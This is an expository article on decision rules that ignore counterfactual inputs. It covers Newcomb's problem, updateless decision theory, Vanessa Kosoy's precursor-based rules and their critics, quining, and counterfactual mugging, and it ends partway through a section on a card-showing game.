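# Decision rules that consider only the input received, and the problems they fail

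## What does a decision rule do with its input?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is not certain what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. It observes an input before it chooses, and the action it takes is its output. A decision rule is a general method for getting from the input to the output, given what the agent believes and wants.

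Most familiar decision rules choose the best output for the input the agent received. They ignore counterfactual inputs, which the agent could have received but did not. This saves a lot of calculation and does no harm in everyday problems, but it can greatly reduce the agent's payoff when that payoff depends on what the agent would have done on some other input. Philosophers and computer scientists have built rules for such cases, and they disagree about whether an agent that loses in one has made a mistake.

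### Inputs, outputs and policies

An agent looks at the morning sky, which is either cloudy or clear, and then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. The sky is the input and the umbrella decision is the output. A policy is a function that assigns an output to every possible input, so it covers both the sky the agent sees and the one it does not. Two inputs and two outputs give four possible policies.

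To rank them, the agent needs a prior and a utility function. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it looks up. For example, it might assign 30% to clouds and then rain, 20% to clouds and a dry day, 10% to a clear sky and then rain, and 40% to a clear sky and a dry day. The utility function assigns a number to how good each result is for the agent. Suppose a day with the umbrella is worth 7 whatever the weather, and a day without it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains.

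| Policy | If cloudy | If clear | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | take | 7.0 |
| 2 | take | leave | 7.5 |
| 3 | leave | take | 5.5 |
| 4 | leave | leave | 6.0 |

An agent ordinarily decides by revising its beliefs and then choosing an action, without comparing these rows. AlephNeil (2010), a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this theory first appeared, describes the steps in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* The agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the data, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. Revising beliefs in this way is called updating. An agent that sees clouds drops the two clear-sky cases and rescales the other two, which puts the probability of rain at 60%.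 Taking the umbrella is then worth 7 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it. Under a clear sky, the probability of rain is 20%, so the agent leaves the umbrella, which is worth 8, compared with 7 for taking it.

So the updating agent behaves just as policy 2 requires, without ever drawing up the table. The reason is that the expected utility of any policy *f* in this example splits into two parts:

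EU(*f*) = P(cloudy) × EU(*f*(cloudy) | cloudy) + P(clear) × EU(*f*(clear) | clear)

For policy 2 this is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5. Each term depends on only one of the two outputs, so the agent can choose each output separately and still get the best policy. This no longer works if what happens under a cloudy sky depends on what the agent would have done under a clear one.

The definitions in *SUDT*, a forum post about a toy decision theory, include possible worlds with a prior over them, situations in which the agent may need to act, and the actions open to it in each situation. The outcome depends on the world and the agent's *whole policy*, so a world can respond to what the agent would do in a situation that never comes up. AlephNeil describes this as a game with "telepathic robots", which are mechanical and have no aims of their own but respond to the player's strategy whether or not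 the player has carried it out yet. They are usually called predictors, a term for any part of the world whose behaviour depends on what the agent does or would do.

### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes the best-known predictor, a being that has never, as far as you know, been wrong about your choices and has often been right about other people's. In front of you are an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The being has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. It made its prediction before you arrived. You can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

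| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence. The agent weighs each outcome by its conditional probability given the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the act has an expected value of $990,000. Given two-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.01, so the act has an expected value of $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

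Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The probabilities of the outcomes still depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence must be causal rather than merely evidential. One way to make this precise is with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent finds the node for its own act, cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets the node to the act under consideration, and follows the arrows forward. No arrow runs from today's choice to yesterday's prediction, so the choice doesn't affect the probability *p* that the million is there. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and the agent two-boxes because that is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

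Both calculations estimate what happens if the agent takes one box, but they hold different things fixed. A causal agent holds the contents of the box fixed, while an evidential agent holds the predictor's track record fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice. Two-boxers think it is absurd to give up $1,000 when the other box is already full or empty. One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up with $1 million.

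Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a simpler version of the dispute in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, cooperating yields 2*p* and defecting yields 2*p* + 1, so a causal agent defects. But because the programs are identical, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. The causal graph omits this link because it is logical, not causal. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a flaw in causal decision theory, but they report that many decision theorists consider defecting rational even here.

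Evaluating actions by conditional probability can also lead an agent to reject the best one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. If it takes the best action, it is therefore probably damaged and would need an expensive reset. An evidential agent counts the cost of the reset against the best action and may reject it. The action really is correlated with damage, but only because damage might cause the action, so the correlation is no guide to the action's value. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a satisfactory theory of such hypotheticals did not yet exist.

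### Three design choices

Updating plays no part in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor did. Causal and evidential decision theory differ over how to evaluate an option. How an agent treats its input is a separate question that involves three choices, which are easy to confuse.

Decision rules differ in whether the agent updates its beliefs on the input. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a rule that does not update, which became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. The agent has its own source code and an input string containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string. It treats the universe as a program, or as a list of candidate programs, that somewhere runs the agent's code. If a candidate never runs the agent on this input and does not otherwise depend on its output, the agent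 can ignore that candidate when comparing outputs, without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

An agent that chooses its policy in advance still uses its input. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far, and its policy assigns a prediction to each possible list. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of draws predicts the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 0.5 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same numbers. The agent learns from the draws without updating, because its policy already contained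 a response to each of them.

Decision rules also differ in what the agent varies when it looks for the best option. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a short formal note, separates two versions of Dai's theory on this point. UDT1, a single-output rule, keeps the prior but varies only the output for the input received. UDT1.1, a whole-policy rule, finds the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior and then gives the output that this policy assigns to the input.

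In the umbrella example, a single-output agent that sees a cloudy sky compares taking and leaving the umbrella across all four kinds of day, including the clear ones, so it has to estimate what it would do on a clear day. The estimate does no harm here because clear days add the same amount to both options, while cloudy days contribute 3.5 for taking and 2 for leaving. A whole-policy agent doesn't need this estimate. It compares the four policies in the table, chooses policy 2, and looks up that policy's output for a cloudy sky, which is "take".

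| Rule | Updates its beliefs on the input? | What does it vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating rule | Yes | The output for the input received |
| Single-output rule (UDT1) | No | The output for the input received |
| Whole-policy rule (UDT1.1) | No | The whole policy |

All three rules take the umbrella when it is cloudy and leave it when it is clear. Telling them apart requires a stranger problem, such as counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards the agent after one result of a coin flip if the agent would have paid after the other result.

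The remaining choice is how the agent identifies itself in its model of the world. To decide which events count as consequences of its choice, it needs some idea of which parts of the world are *it*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two robots with the same source code and the same experiences. Whether one of them should reason as though it controlled both depends on where it draws the boundary around itself. UDT in its usual form draws the boundary by source code, so the behavior of anything running the agent's program depends on the agent's decision. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Identity and quining in UDT*, proposes that the agent identify itself by its origin instead. It considers the program or person that built it (the precursor) and asks what follows if the precursor's product (the successor) behaves in one way or another. This choice is independent of the other two,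 and Kosoy gives origin-based rules that choose a whole policy as well as one that chooses a single output.

### Logical uncertainty and quining

Ordinary probability theory creates a problem for an agent that reasons about its own program. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard the truth is to work out. What a deterministic program returns on a given input is a logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a perfect Bayesian that knows its own source code should already know what it is going to do. Every other action then has probability zero, and calculating what would happen given one of those actions means dividing zero by zero.

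Real reasoners are not in that position. Someone who has never looked up the millionth decimal digit of pi can reasonably assign a probability of one half to its being even, though the digit is not random. Uncertainty about the result of a computation one has not yet carried out is called logical uncertainty. Kosoy describes handling it as using limited computing to assign probabilities to the results of a larger computation, so the probabilities depend on how much computing is available. An agent with this uncertainty can treat its own output as undecided while it deliberates. Dai's rule requires a way to handle logical uncertainty, but Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that would supply the probabilities and called the general problem open. Ten years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed it as an open problem.

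To reason about its own program the agent also needs a description of that program, and it may seem that no program could contain one: the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is the programming technique that gets around this. Here is a complete program in the language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
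print(s % s)
```

When the program runs, it prints exactly these two lines. The first line stores a template with a gap in it (the `%r`), and the second fills the gap with the template itself. There is no infinite regress because the program uses the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material. A program can do more with this text than print it. For example, an agent can use it to ask "what follows if the program with *this* text returns *Y* on input *X*?"

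The main benefit is that the agent can coordinate with copies of itself. It cannot predict its own output before it has finished computing it. But if it finds its own source code elsewhere in the world, it can infer that the other program computes the same function, which is often all it needs to know.

An agent's description of itself does not settle what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a program takes $5 when it could have taken $10. The program searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is always true.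 So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and by Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove such a guarantee, one can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and given a long enough search the program finds it and takes the $5.

Quining also presupposes that the agent can get at its own source code. People, as far as anyone can tell, cannot.

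## How can an agent choose without referring to its own source code?

In her 2015 post *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy proposed that the agent refer to its precursor instead. The post was partly meant for agents that cannot read their own code, but she also thought that agents that can read it should not use it to locate themselves in the world, because source code alone gives them too little information. Someone who builds an AI and puts it inside a robot knows where it is. There is no obvious reason to let the AI regard another machine as itself just because that machine runs the same program, or one whose results are correlated with the AI's under logical uncertainty.

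Kosoy also had a practical worry about UDT, which takes in a finite string of bits and returns another, whereas a realistic AI has continuous streams of input and output. Such an AI would have to account for its own hardware, and she thought the natural way to describe that hardware to it was through a model of the process that produced it.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

Her main argument is a variation on Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the boxes as usual, but it simulates a UDT agent instead of the player, whoever the player is. It puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone had published the same puzzle in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) as a challenge to timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky that also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

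A UDT player finds its own source code in the predictor's simulation. The simulated agent will decide whatever the player decides, so the player reasons as in the ordinary problem, takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, as always. The closed box is full because the simulated UDT agent one-boxed, so the causal agent gets $1,001,000 (Kosoy's post misprints the figure). An evidential agent can work out what the simulated agent did and take both boxes too. drnickbone noted that if the predictor put almost $1,000,000 in the open box, the other agents would get nearly twice as much as the one it simulates.

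Kosoy didn't take this as a point in favour of causal decision theory. She was bothered that a UDT agent facing this problem would rewrite itself as some other kind of agent if it could, which means that UDT is not reflectively consistent. She blamed this inconsistency on the way UDT agents identify themselves.

She then had the predictor simulate XDT, her name for the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be. She expected an XDT player to take both boxes and get only $1,000. The precursor, which is about to write the program that will play, loses nothing by writing an XDT agent, even though $1,000 seems a poor result for a correct theory. The predictor will simulate XDT no matter what the precursor writes, so if XDT two-boxes, the closed box will be empty. A successor that one-boxes would then get nothing, and no successor could get more than $1,000.

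| The predictor simulates | A UDT player gets | An XDT player gets | A causal player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XDT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A commenter called Manfred thought the bottom row was a mistake. He argued that an XDT player's decision determines what the simulated XDT agent does, so the player can get $1,000,000 by taking one box instead of $1,000 by taking both. Kosoy replied that in this problem two-boxing pays every player $1,000 and one-boxing pays $0. Manfred answered that those figures are correct only if XDT two-boxes, which was the point in dispute. Nate Soares made a similar objection, arguing that no agent can get $1,001,000 from the version of the problem aimed at itself, but it can choose between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and Kosoy's reasoning selects a theory that chooses the $1,000.

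They disagree because they want different things from a decision theory. For Kosoy, the correct theory is the program that a rational precursor should write, meaning that no other program would have earned that precursor more. XDT passes this test if it two-boxes. If it one-boxed, it would fail despite earning $1,000,000, because a two-boxer would have earned $1,001,000. Manfred and Soares instead compare the results of XDT's own possible decisions, and by that measure one-boxing is better by $999,000. Kosoy's test has the same drawback as the usual analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only result that neither player can improve on by switching alone, but is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

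Kosoy's agents still one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the predictor first runs the precursor and then simulates the program it outputs. The precursor's choice of program then affects what is in the box, and Kosoy agrees that one-boxing is correct.

### From quining to the precursor

Kosoy turns this into a decision rule using three programs. The precursor, P, writes the successor, A. The successor takes an input *i* and returns an output. The universe, U, returns the utility as a number. Empty brackets mean that a program runs without input, so P() is the program the precursor writes, and P()(*j*) is what that program returns on input *j*. E stands for expected value under logical uncertainty, and "argmax over *f*" means the *f* that maximizes the expression after it.

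In this notation, the usual form of UDT is:

(1) A(*i*) = (argmax over *f* of E[U() | A(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every *j*])(*i*)

This is the whole-policy rule UDT1.1. To evaluate a policy *f*, the agent supposes that its own program returns *f*(*j*) on every input *j*. The (*i*) at the end applies the best policy to the input received. Because A appears on both sides of the equation, the program has to contain a description of itself, which it can get by quining.

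Kosoy's simplest change is to replace A on the right-hand side with the program that the precursor writes:

(2) A(*i*) = (argmax over *f* of E[U() | P()(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every *j*])(*i*)

The agent now needs a description of its precursor but not of itself. However, its reasoning can still link its choice to the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor in an anti-Newcomb problem runs rule (2) directly and never runs the precursor. By Kosoy's standard, the agent should take both boxes. But it isn't certain what program its precursor writes, and with enough computing power it may suspect that the program is "an agent that follows rule (2)". If it does, then supposing that the precursor's program one-boxes raises the probability it assigns to the simulated agent one-boxing too.

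Even a small suspicion that it is the simulated agent can lead the agent to one-box. Suppose the agent gives this suspicion probability *q*, whichever choice it is considering, and otherwise treats the simulation as independent of its own choice. One-boxing then raises the probability of a full box by *q*, which is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and costs the $1,000 in the open box. So the agent one-boxes whenever *q* is above 0.1%. It would leave with $1,000,000, since the simulated agent would reason in the same way. By Kosoy's definition, one-boxing here is still an error, because a precursor in that position would have earned $1,001,000 by writing a two-boxer.

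Her remedy is to have the agent imagine a successor that doesn't reason at all:

(3) A(*i*) = (argmax over *f* of E[U() | P() = LUT(*f*)])(*i*)

LUT(*f*) is a program that stores the policy *f* as a lookup table, with an answer for each input. For the umbrella problem, the table would have two rows, one for a cloudy sky and one for a clear sky. If the agent supposes that the precursor wrote a table containing the entry "take both boxes", it learns nothing about what a reasoner following rule (3) would conclude, so the unwanted correlation disappears. A predictor that runs the precursor would still simulate the table, so the agent still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

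Lookup tables are hopelessly large for any realistic input. An input of just 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ rows. Kosoy thought it made no sense to search through objects of that size, or to imagine them running on the agent's hardware, and she pointed out that rule (1) has the same defect. She therefore replaced the tables with programs:

(4) A(*i*) = (argmax over π of E[U() | P() = π])(*i*)

Here π can be any program that takes an input and returns an output. A short program can cover an enormous number of inputs, just as a multiplication routine can replace an endless table of products. But the candidates now include programs that reason, and one of them may follow rule (4) itself. If the agent judges that program best and runs it, the program begins the same search, may reach the same answer, and so on without ever producing an output.

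A time limit prevents this:

(4′) A(*i*) = (argmax over π of E[U() | P() = S(π)])(*i*)

Out of a total time T, the agent spends T₁ on the search and the rest on running the winning program. S(π) is a program that does nothing for T₁ and then runs π for the remaining time. The agent has to evaluate S(π) instead of π because it can't start π until T₁ has passed, and by then a program that needs all of T is of no use.

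All of these rules, including (4′), choose a response to every input. Kosoy found this wasteful, because the agent spends T₁ working out what to do in general while ignoring the input it received.

### Choosing only the first line

Rule (5) drops the search for a whole policy:

(5) A(*i*) = argmax over *o* of E[U() | P() ∈ F(*i*, *o*)]

F(*i*, *o*) is the set of all programs that begin by checking whether the input is *i* and, if it is, return *o* and stop. On a cloudy morning, one of the openings to consider would look like this in Python:

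```python
def successor(sky):
    if sky == "cloudy":
        return "take"
    ...  # any instructions at all
```

The agent supposes that its precursor wrote some program with this opening and estimates the utility. It does the same with "leave" in place of "take", then chooses the output with the higher estimate. It therefore compares two cases rather than four policies, and it would still compare only two if the input were 100 bits long and there were still two possible outputs. It also needs no description of its own source code.

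The imagined opening line resembles the cut in a causal graph, but the agent makes the cut earlier, when its precursor wrote the program. Anything that depends on that program changes with it, including a prediction from someone who ran the program yesterday. The prediction doesn't change if the predictor runs only its own copy of rule (5). So, if the expected values come out as intended, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and both boxes in the anti-Newcomb problem.

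Rule (5) is a single-output rule. The input tells the agent which opening line to consider, but the agent doesn't use it to revise its probabilities for different worlds, so it can still pay in counterfactual mugging. However, the agent has to guess what the rest of the program does on other inputs, which is a problem when outputs for different inputs must be coordinated. Kosoy accepted that a rule that ignores counterfactual inputs fails a large class of problems, and her rule (6) reintroduces quining to handle them.

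### Problems built to defeat one theory

Several readers doubted that the anti-Newcomb problem revealed a flaw in UDT. A commenter called KnaveOfAllTrades imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that begins to run a particular algorithm. That algorithm does very badly there, but the same scenario could be built against any algorithm. A similar example from the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* is Alphabetic Decision Theory, which picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. It does very well if a predictor pays its followers $1,000 and tortures everybody else for a year.

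Kosoy responded by asking for success only in decision-determined problems, a term she took from Yudkowsky. In these problems, the payoff depends on what the agent decides or would decide, not on the algorithm it uses. This rules out the proton beam and keeps Newcomb's problem. It also keeps the anti-Newcomb problem, since any two players who take the same boxes get the same money. One commenter on drnickbone's post argued that the anti-Newcomb problem is unfair because the players have different information, since every player except the TDT agent can tell that it isn't in the simulation.

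Even a decision-determined problem can be designed to make a particular theory fail, and Kosoy gave an example herself. The player chooses from a finite set of options, and the predictor penalises the player if the choice matches what XDT would choose. If XDT always makes the same choice, the predictor always penalises it but never penalises an agent that chooses differently. Kosoy solved this by giving XDT a source of random bits. If there are two options and XDT picks each half the time, every player has a 50% chance of a match, so no player does better than XDT.

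V_V, another commenter, objected that the predictor could work out XDT's probabilities and penalise those. Kosoy thought this depended on whose probabilities the predictor looked at. If it penalises the player for using a specified distribution, the player can use a different one. If it measures XDT's distribution and compares it with a single choice by the player, choosing uniformly is as good as anything else. A predictor that measures both distributions and penalises a close match is harder to handle. For this case, Kosoy needed the player to have random bits that all its copies share and the predictor cannot see, like a password from the precursor. V_V complained that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that the remaining class of problems still includes Newcomb's problem and is much wider than the class causal decision theory handles well.

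However, randomising fails in another of drnickbone's puzzles from 2012. There are ten numbered boxes, and the player may take one. The predictor runs many simulations of a TDT agent, finds the box the agent is least likely to take, and puts $1,000,000 there. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number. The TDT agent's best plan is to choose each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the TDT agent has a 10% chance of getting it. Every other agent can work out that the money is in box 1 and take that box.

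Replacing TDT with XDT doesn't help. The money is then in the box XDT is least likely to take. With ten boxes, the probability of taking that one is at most 10%, so XDT gets the money at most one time in ten, while a program that always takes that box gets it every time. A precursor could therefore always have written something better than XDT, and by Kosoy's definition no theory is correct for this problem. She had hoped for a theory that was optimal on some reasonable class of problems and suggested the decision-determined ones, but that class is too wide because it includes this problem, where the payoff depends only on which box the player takes.

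An agent can also earn less than another without having chosen badly. In a variation from the discussion of drnickbone's post, the predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a TDT agent, and fills the closed box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. A TDT player one-boxes and gets $500,000 on average, while a causal player averages $501,000 because it also takes the open box. The causal player earns more only because TDT agents one-box. If they took both boxes too, the closed box would always be empty and either player would get $1,000.

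Another agent doing better than UDT in a problem designed around UDT is only weak evidence against UDT. Kosoy's stronger objection is that the precursor knows which machine is the player and which is only a simulation, and an agent that identifies itself by its code discards that information.

### Reasoning from a false premise

Soares's more basic objection to Kosoy's rules was that they make the agent reason from false premises. The precursor wrote one particular program. If that program doesn't begin "if the sky is cloudy, take the umbrella", an agent following rule (5) still has to estimate what would follow if it did. The same difficulty arises for an agent that conditions on an action it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein thought that making the agent uncertain about what it will do only partly solves this, because misleading correlations can remain, as in their cosmic-ray example.

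Moving the supposition back to the precursor doesn't remove such correlations. For example, a precursor that would write a strange opening line may be careless, and the agent might count the other results of that carelessness against the line.

Soares expected trouble in two kinds of case. In the first, the agent gets paid only if its program has a certain length. The imagined extra line changes the length, so an agent using rule (5) could be badly misled. Kosoy could dismiss this case, because the payoff doesn't depend on the agent's decisions. The second case is harder to dismiss. It involves opponents that read the agent's source code before they act. When the agent imagines an extra line in its program, nothing guarantees that the line also appears in the copy the opponent is reading. Kosoy conceded that she still mostly only hoped to have the expected values her rules used. She thought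 studying how a decision rule would use them was worthwhile, since this might show what properties they need.

A later LessWrong post, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, includes a proposal close to hers. The same source code cannot produce two policies, so an agent asking what would have happened if it had acted differently should imagine having different source code. This helps with the program that takes $5 instead of $10, where the faulty proof works by establishing that the program takes the $5. An agent that believes it would have a different program if it took the $10 can accept the proof and still evaluate the $10 on its merits.

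The comments on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* raise an objection that also applies to Kosoy's rules. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always yielded 10. It now asks what would happen if its program went right. A program that does so after all that experience probably comes from a very different world, perhaps one where this choice hardly ever arises and going right yields 100. The agent might then go right, for reasons unrelated to its actual situation. The proposal's defender admitted that some ways of imagining different code are "stupid", and that a problem could be designed to punish an agent for using them. The example was inserting special cases into the source code, which is what rule (5) does. Soares thought that Kosoy had applied the problem of false premises in new places without solving it, and he seems to have been right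 about this.

### A successor that can check

Wei Dai noticed a related problem. A successor with more computing power than its precursor can run the precursor and see what program it outputs. The successor then knows that this program doesn't begin with the line it is considering, so it has to calculate an expected value given something it knows to be false. Dai had hoped that decision theory wouldn't need a method for doing that.

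Kosoy proposed that the successor should estimate expected values using only about as much computing power as the precursor had. A precursor cannot simulate itself, so with that much power the precursor's output is still uncertain. The successor could use its extra power to compare more options and, under rule (4′), to run the program it chose for longer.

This would let the calculation proceed, but only because the agent ignores a fact it could easily establish. It also requires a figure for the precursor's computing power, which is straightforward to give when one program writes another but much less so when the precursor is a human programmer. Kosoy agreed that a programmer could not realistically write a formal model of herself into an AI. She planned to use a generic precursor instead, averaged over all the theories of physics that contain the AI's hardware. The weights would come from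 Solomonoff induction, which gives every computable hypothesis a prior probability and favours those with shorter programs.

### The case for quining

V_V expected Kosoy's agents to lose the main benefit of quining, cooperation with copies, if they identified themselves by origin. Kosoy replied that two of them would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if their precursors were symmetric, because supposing that one precursor writes a cooperator implies that the other does too. An agent using rule (4′) can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, because a UDT agent is one of the programs it can choose to run. Her other rules didn't seem to allow this, and she considered it a good argument for (4′).

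She thought an agent should cooperate with only some copies of itself. If someone copied the successor after its creation, or copied the precursor and used it to make a second successor, then the precursor's decision affects what the other program does, and cooperation makes sense. If an identical program exists by coincidence, the precursor does better to write a defector, which gets 3 against a cooperator instead of 2. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar distinction for a programmer who works on one of two identical agents. The programmer should make the agent cooperate if writing its code before the copying, but should make it defect if able to change the code afterward.

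It may be hard to tell when a resemblance is a coincidence. Dai asked Kosoy to imagine an AI built by humans meeting one built by aliens in space, where each can build up its arms or hold back. If only one side arms, it can conquer the other, but if both do, they reach a stalemate and waste their resources. Dai suggested, and Kosoy agreed, that under Kosoy's approach the human-built AI's choice would depend on how strongly it thinks its designer's reasoning is correlated with the alien designer's. A quining agent would instead look for a correlation between the two AIs. Neither Dai nor Kosoy offered a way to measure such a correlation.

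Quining raises its own difficulty, because the agent must decide how similar another program has to be to count as the same. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, one commenter imagined two TDT programs that differ only in a code comment, which doesn't affect what a program does. One program's comment reads "Alice" and the other's reads "Bob". If the predictor in the anti-Newcomb problem announces that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not the simulation and take both boxes. This benefits Bob, but drnickbone worried that programs that distinguish themselves so easily would also stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except with exact clones.

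The commenter replied that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a program that matches their own apart from one comment, so they are in the same position and should reach the same decision. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the simulated Alice reads about a simulation of Alice, while Bob reads about somebody else, so their inputs differ. That may be the right distinction, but to draw it the agent has to recognise when two programs are doing the same thing with equivalent inputs. Searching the world for its own source code is no longer enough.

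Soares did not see why Kosoy was so keen to avoid quining. He thought a fairly simple change would let an agent work with a probability distribution over what its source code might be, so that it wouldn't need an exact copy. Another commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* pointed out that quining is also convenient for research, because it lets researchers describe agents in provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove, which provides fast methods for working out what those agents will do.

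Kosoy later stopped worrying that people can't read their own source code. A person can apply a decision theory by following a written procedure that uses quining to refer to its own text, without knowing what program their brain is running.

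## What is lost by updating on the input received?

In the umbrella example, an updating agent could safely drop the clear-sky cases on a cloudy day, because they added the same amount to the value of either choice. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which the dropped cases favour one choice over the other.

### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor that never lies or errs tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on your answer.

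Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract that would fine you $1,000 for refusing. You will never meet the predictor again, so paying cannot earn you anything in a later round. The coin is also deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, and you don't care about the few in which it lands heads.

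Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is:

EU(pay) = P(tails) × (−$100) + P(heads) × $10,000 = −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950

Refusing is worth $0. An agent that updates on "the coin came up tails" replaces the two probabilities with 1 and 0:

EU(pay | tails) = 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100

Updating removes the heads term, the only one in which paying earns anything. That term belongs to a world where the agent receives a different input, but its size depends on what the agent would do on *this* input. So, unlike in the umbrella example, the expected utility of a policy doesn't split into one part for each output.

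The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to matter. If it is right 51% of the time, whatever the agent's policy, then under the prior, paying is worth $2,500 and refusing is worth $2,450. Paying is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.5%.

Updating does harm only if your payoff in the world you ruled out depends on what you would do in this one. In an example from the comments on Nesov's post, a company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay him, but one asked whether Bob would have handed over the winnings only if you were the sort of person who would repay him. If he would have given you the prize regardless, the term that updating deletes is $10,000 whether or not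 you repay him. Updating then does no harm, though you may still owe Bob the money for ordinary reasons.

The deleted terms can also count against paying. Another commenter imagined a second predictor, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first one. Suppose the agent expects to meet one of the two, with probability *p* that it is the second. Paying the first predictor is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so the agent should refuse if *p* is above about 33%. An agent that doesn't update has to rely on its prior for probabilities like *p*.

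In Nesov's version, the agent that pays ends up $100 poorer whenever the coin lands tails. In a symmetric version, the agent that refuses does worse on either result. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the opposite result. An agent that pays on either result is certain to gain $9,900. An agent that updates, and treats its behaviour on the opposite result as already fixed, keeps its $100 and is certain to gain nothing.

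### Keeping a secret

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging, though it needs no supernatural predictor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability *p* that the card is high. He loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high. If he believes the card is high with probability *q*, his expected loss is (1 − *q*)*p*² + *q*(1 − *p*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so he does best to announce his true belief. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is low.

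They play once, and Alice gets a low card. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result she could have. An Alice who updates on her card therefore shows it. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If he knows that she shows low cards, he will conclude that a card she hides must be high. Her losses under each policy are:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
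|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

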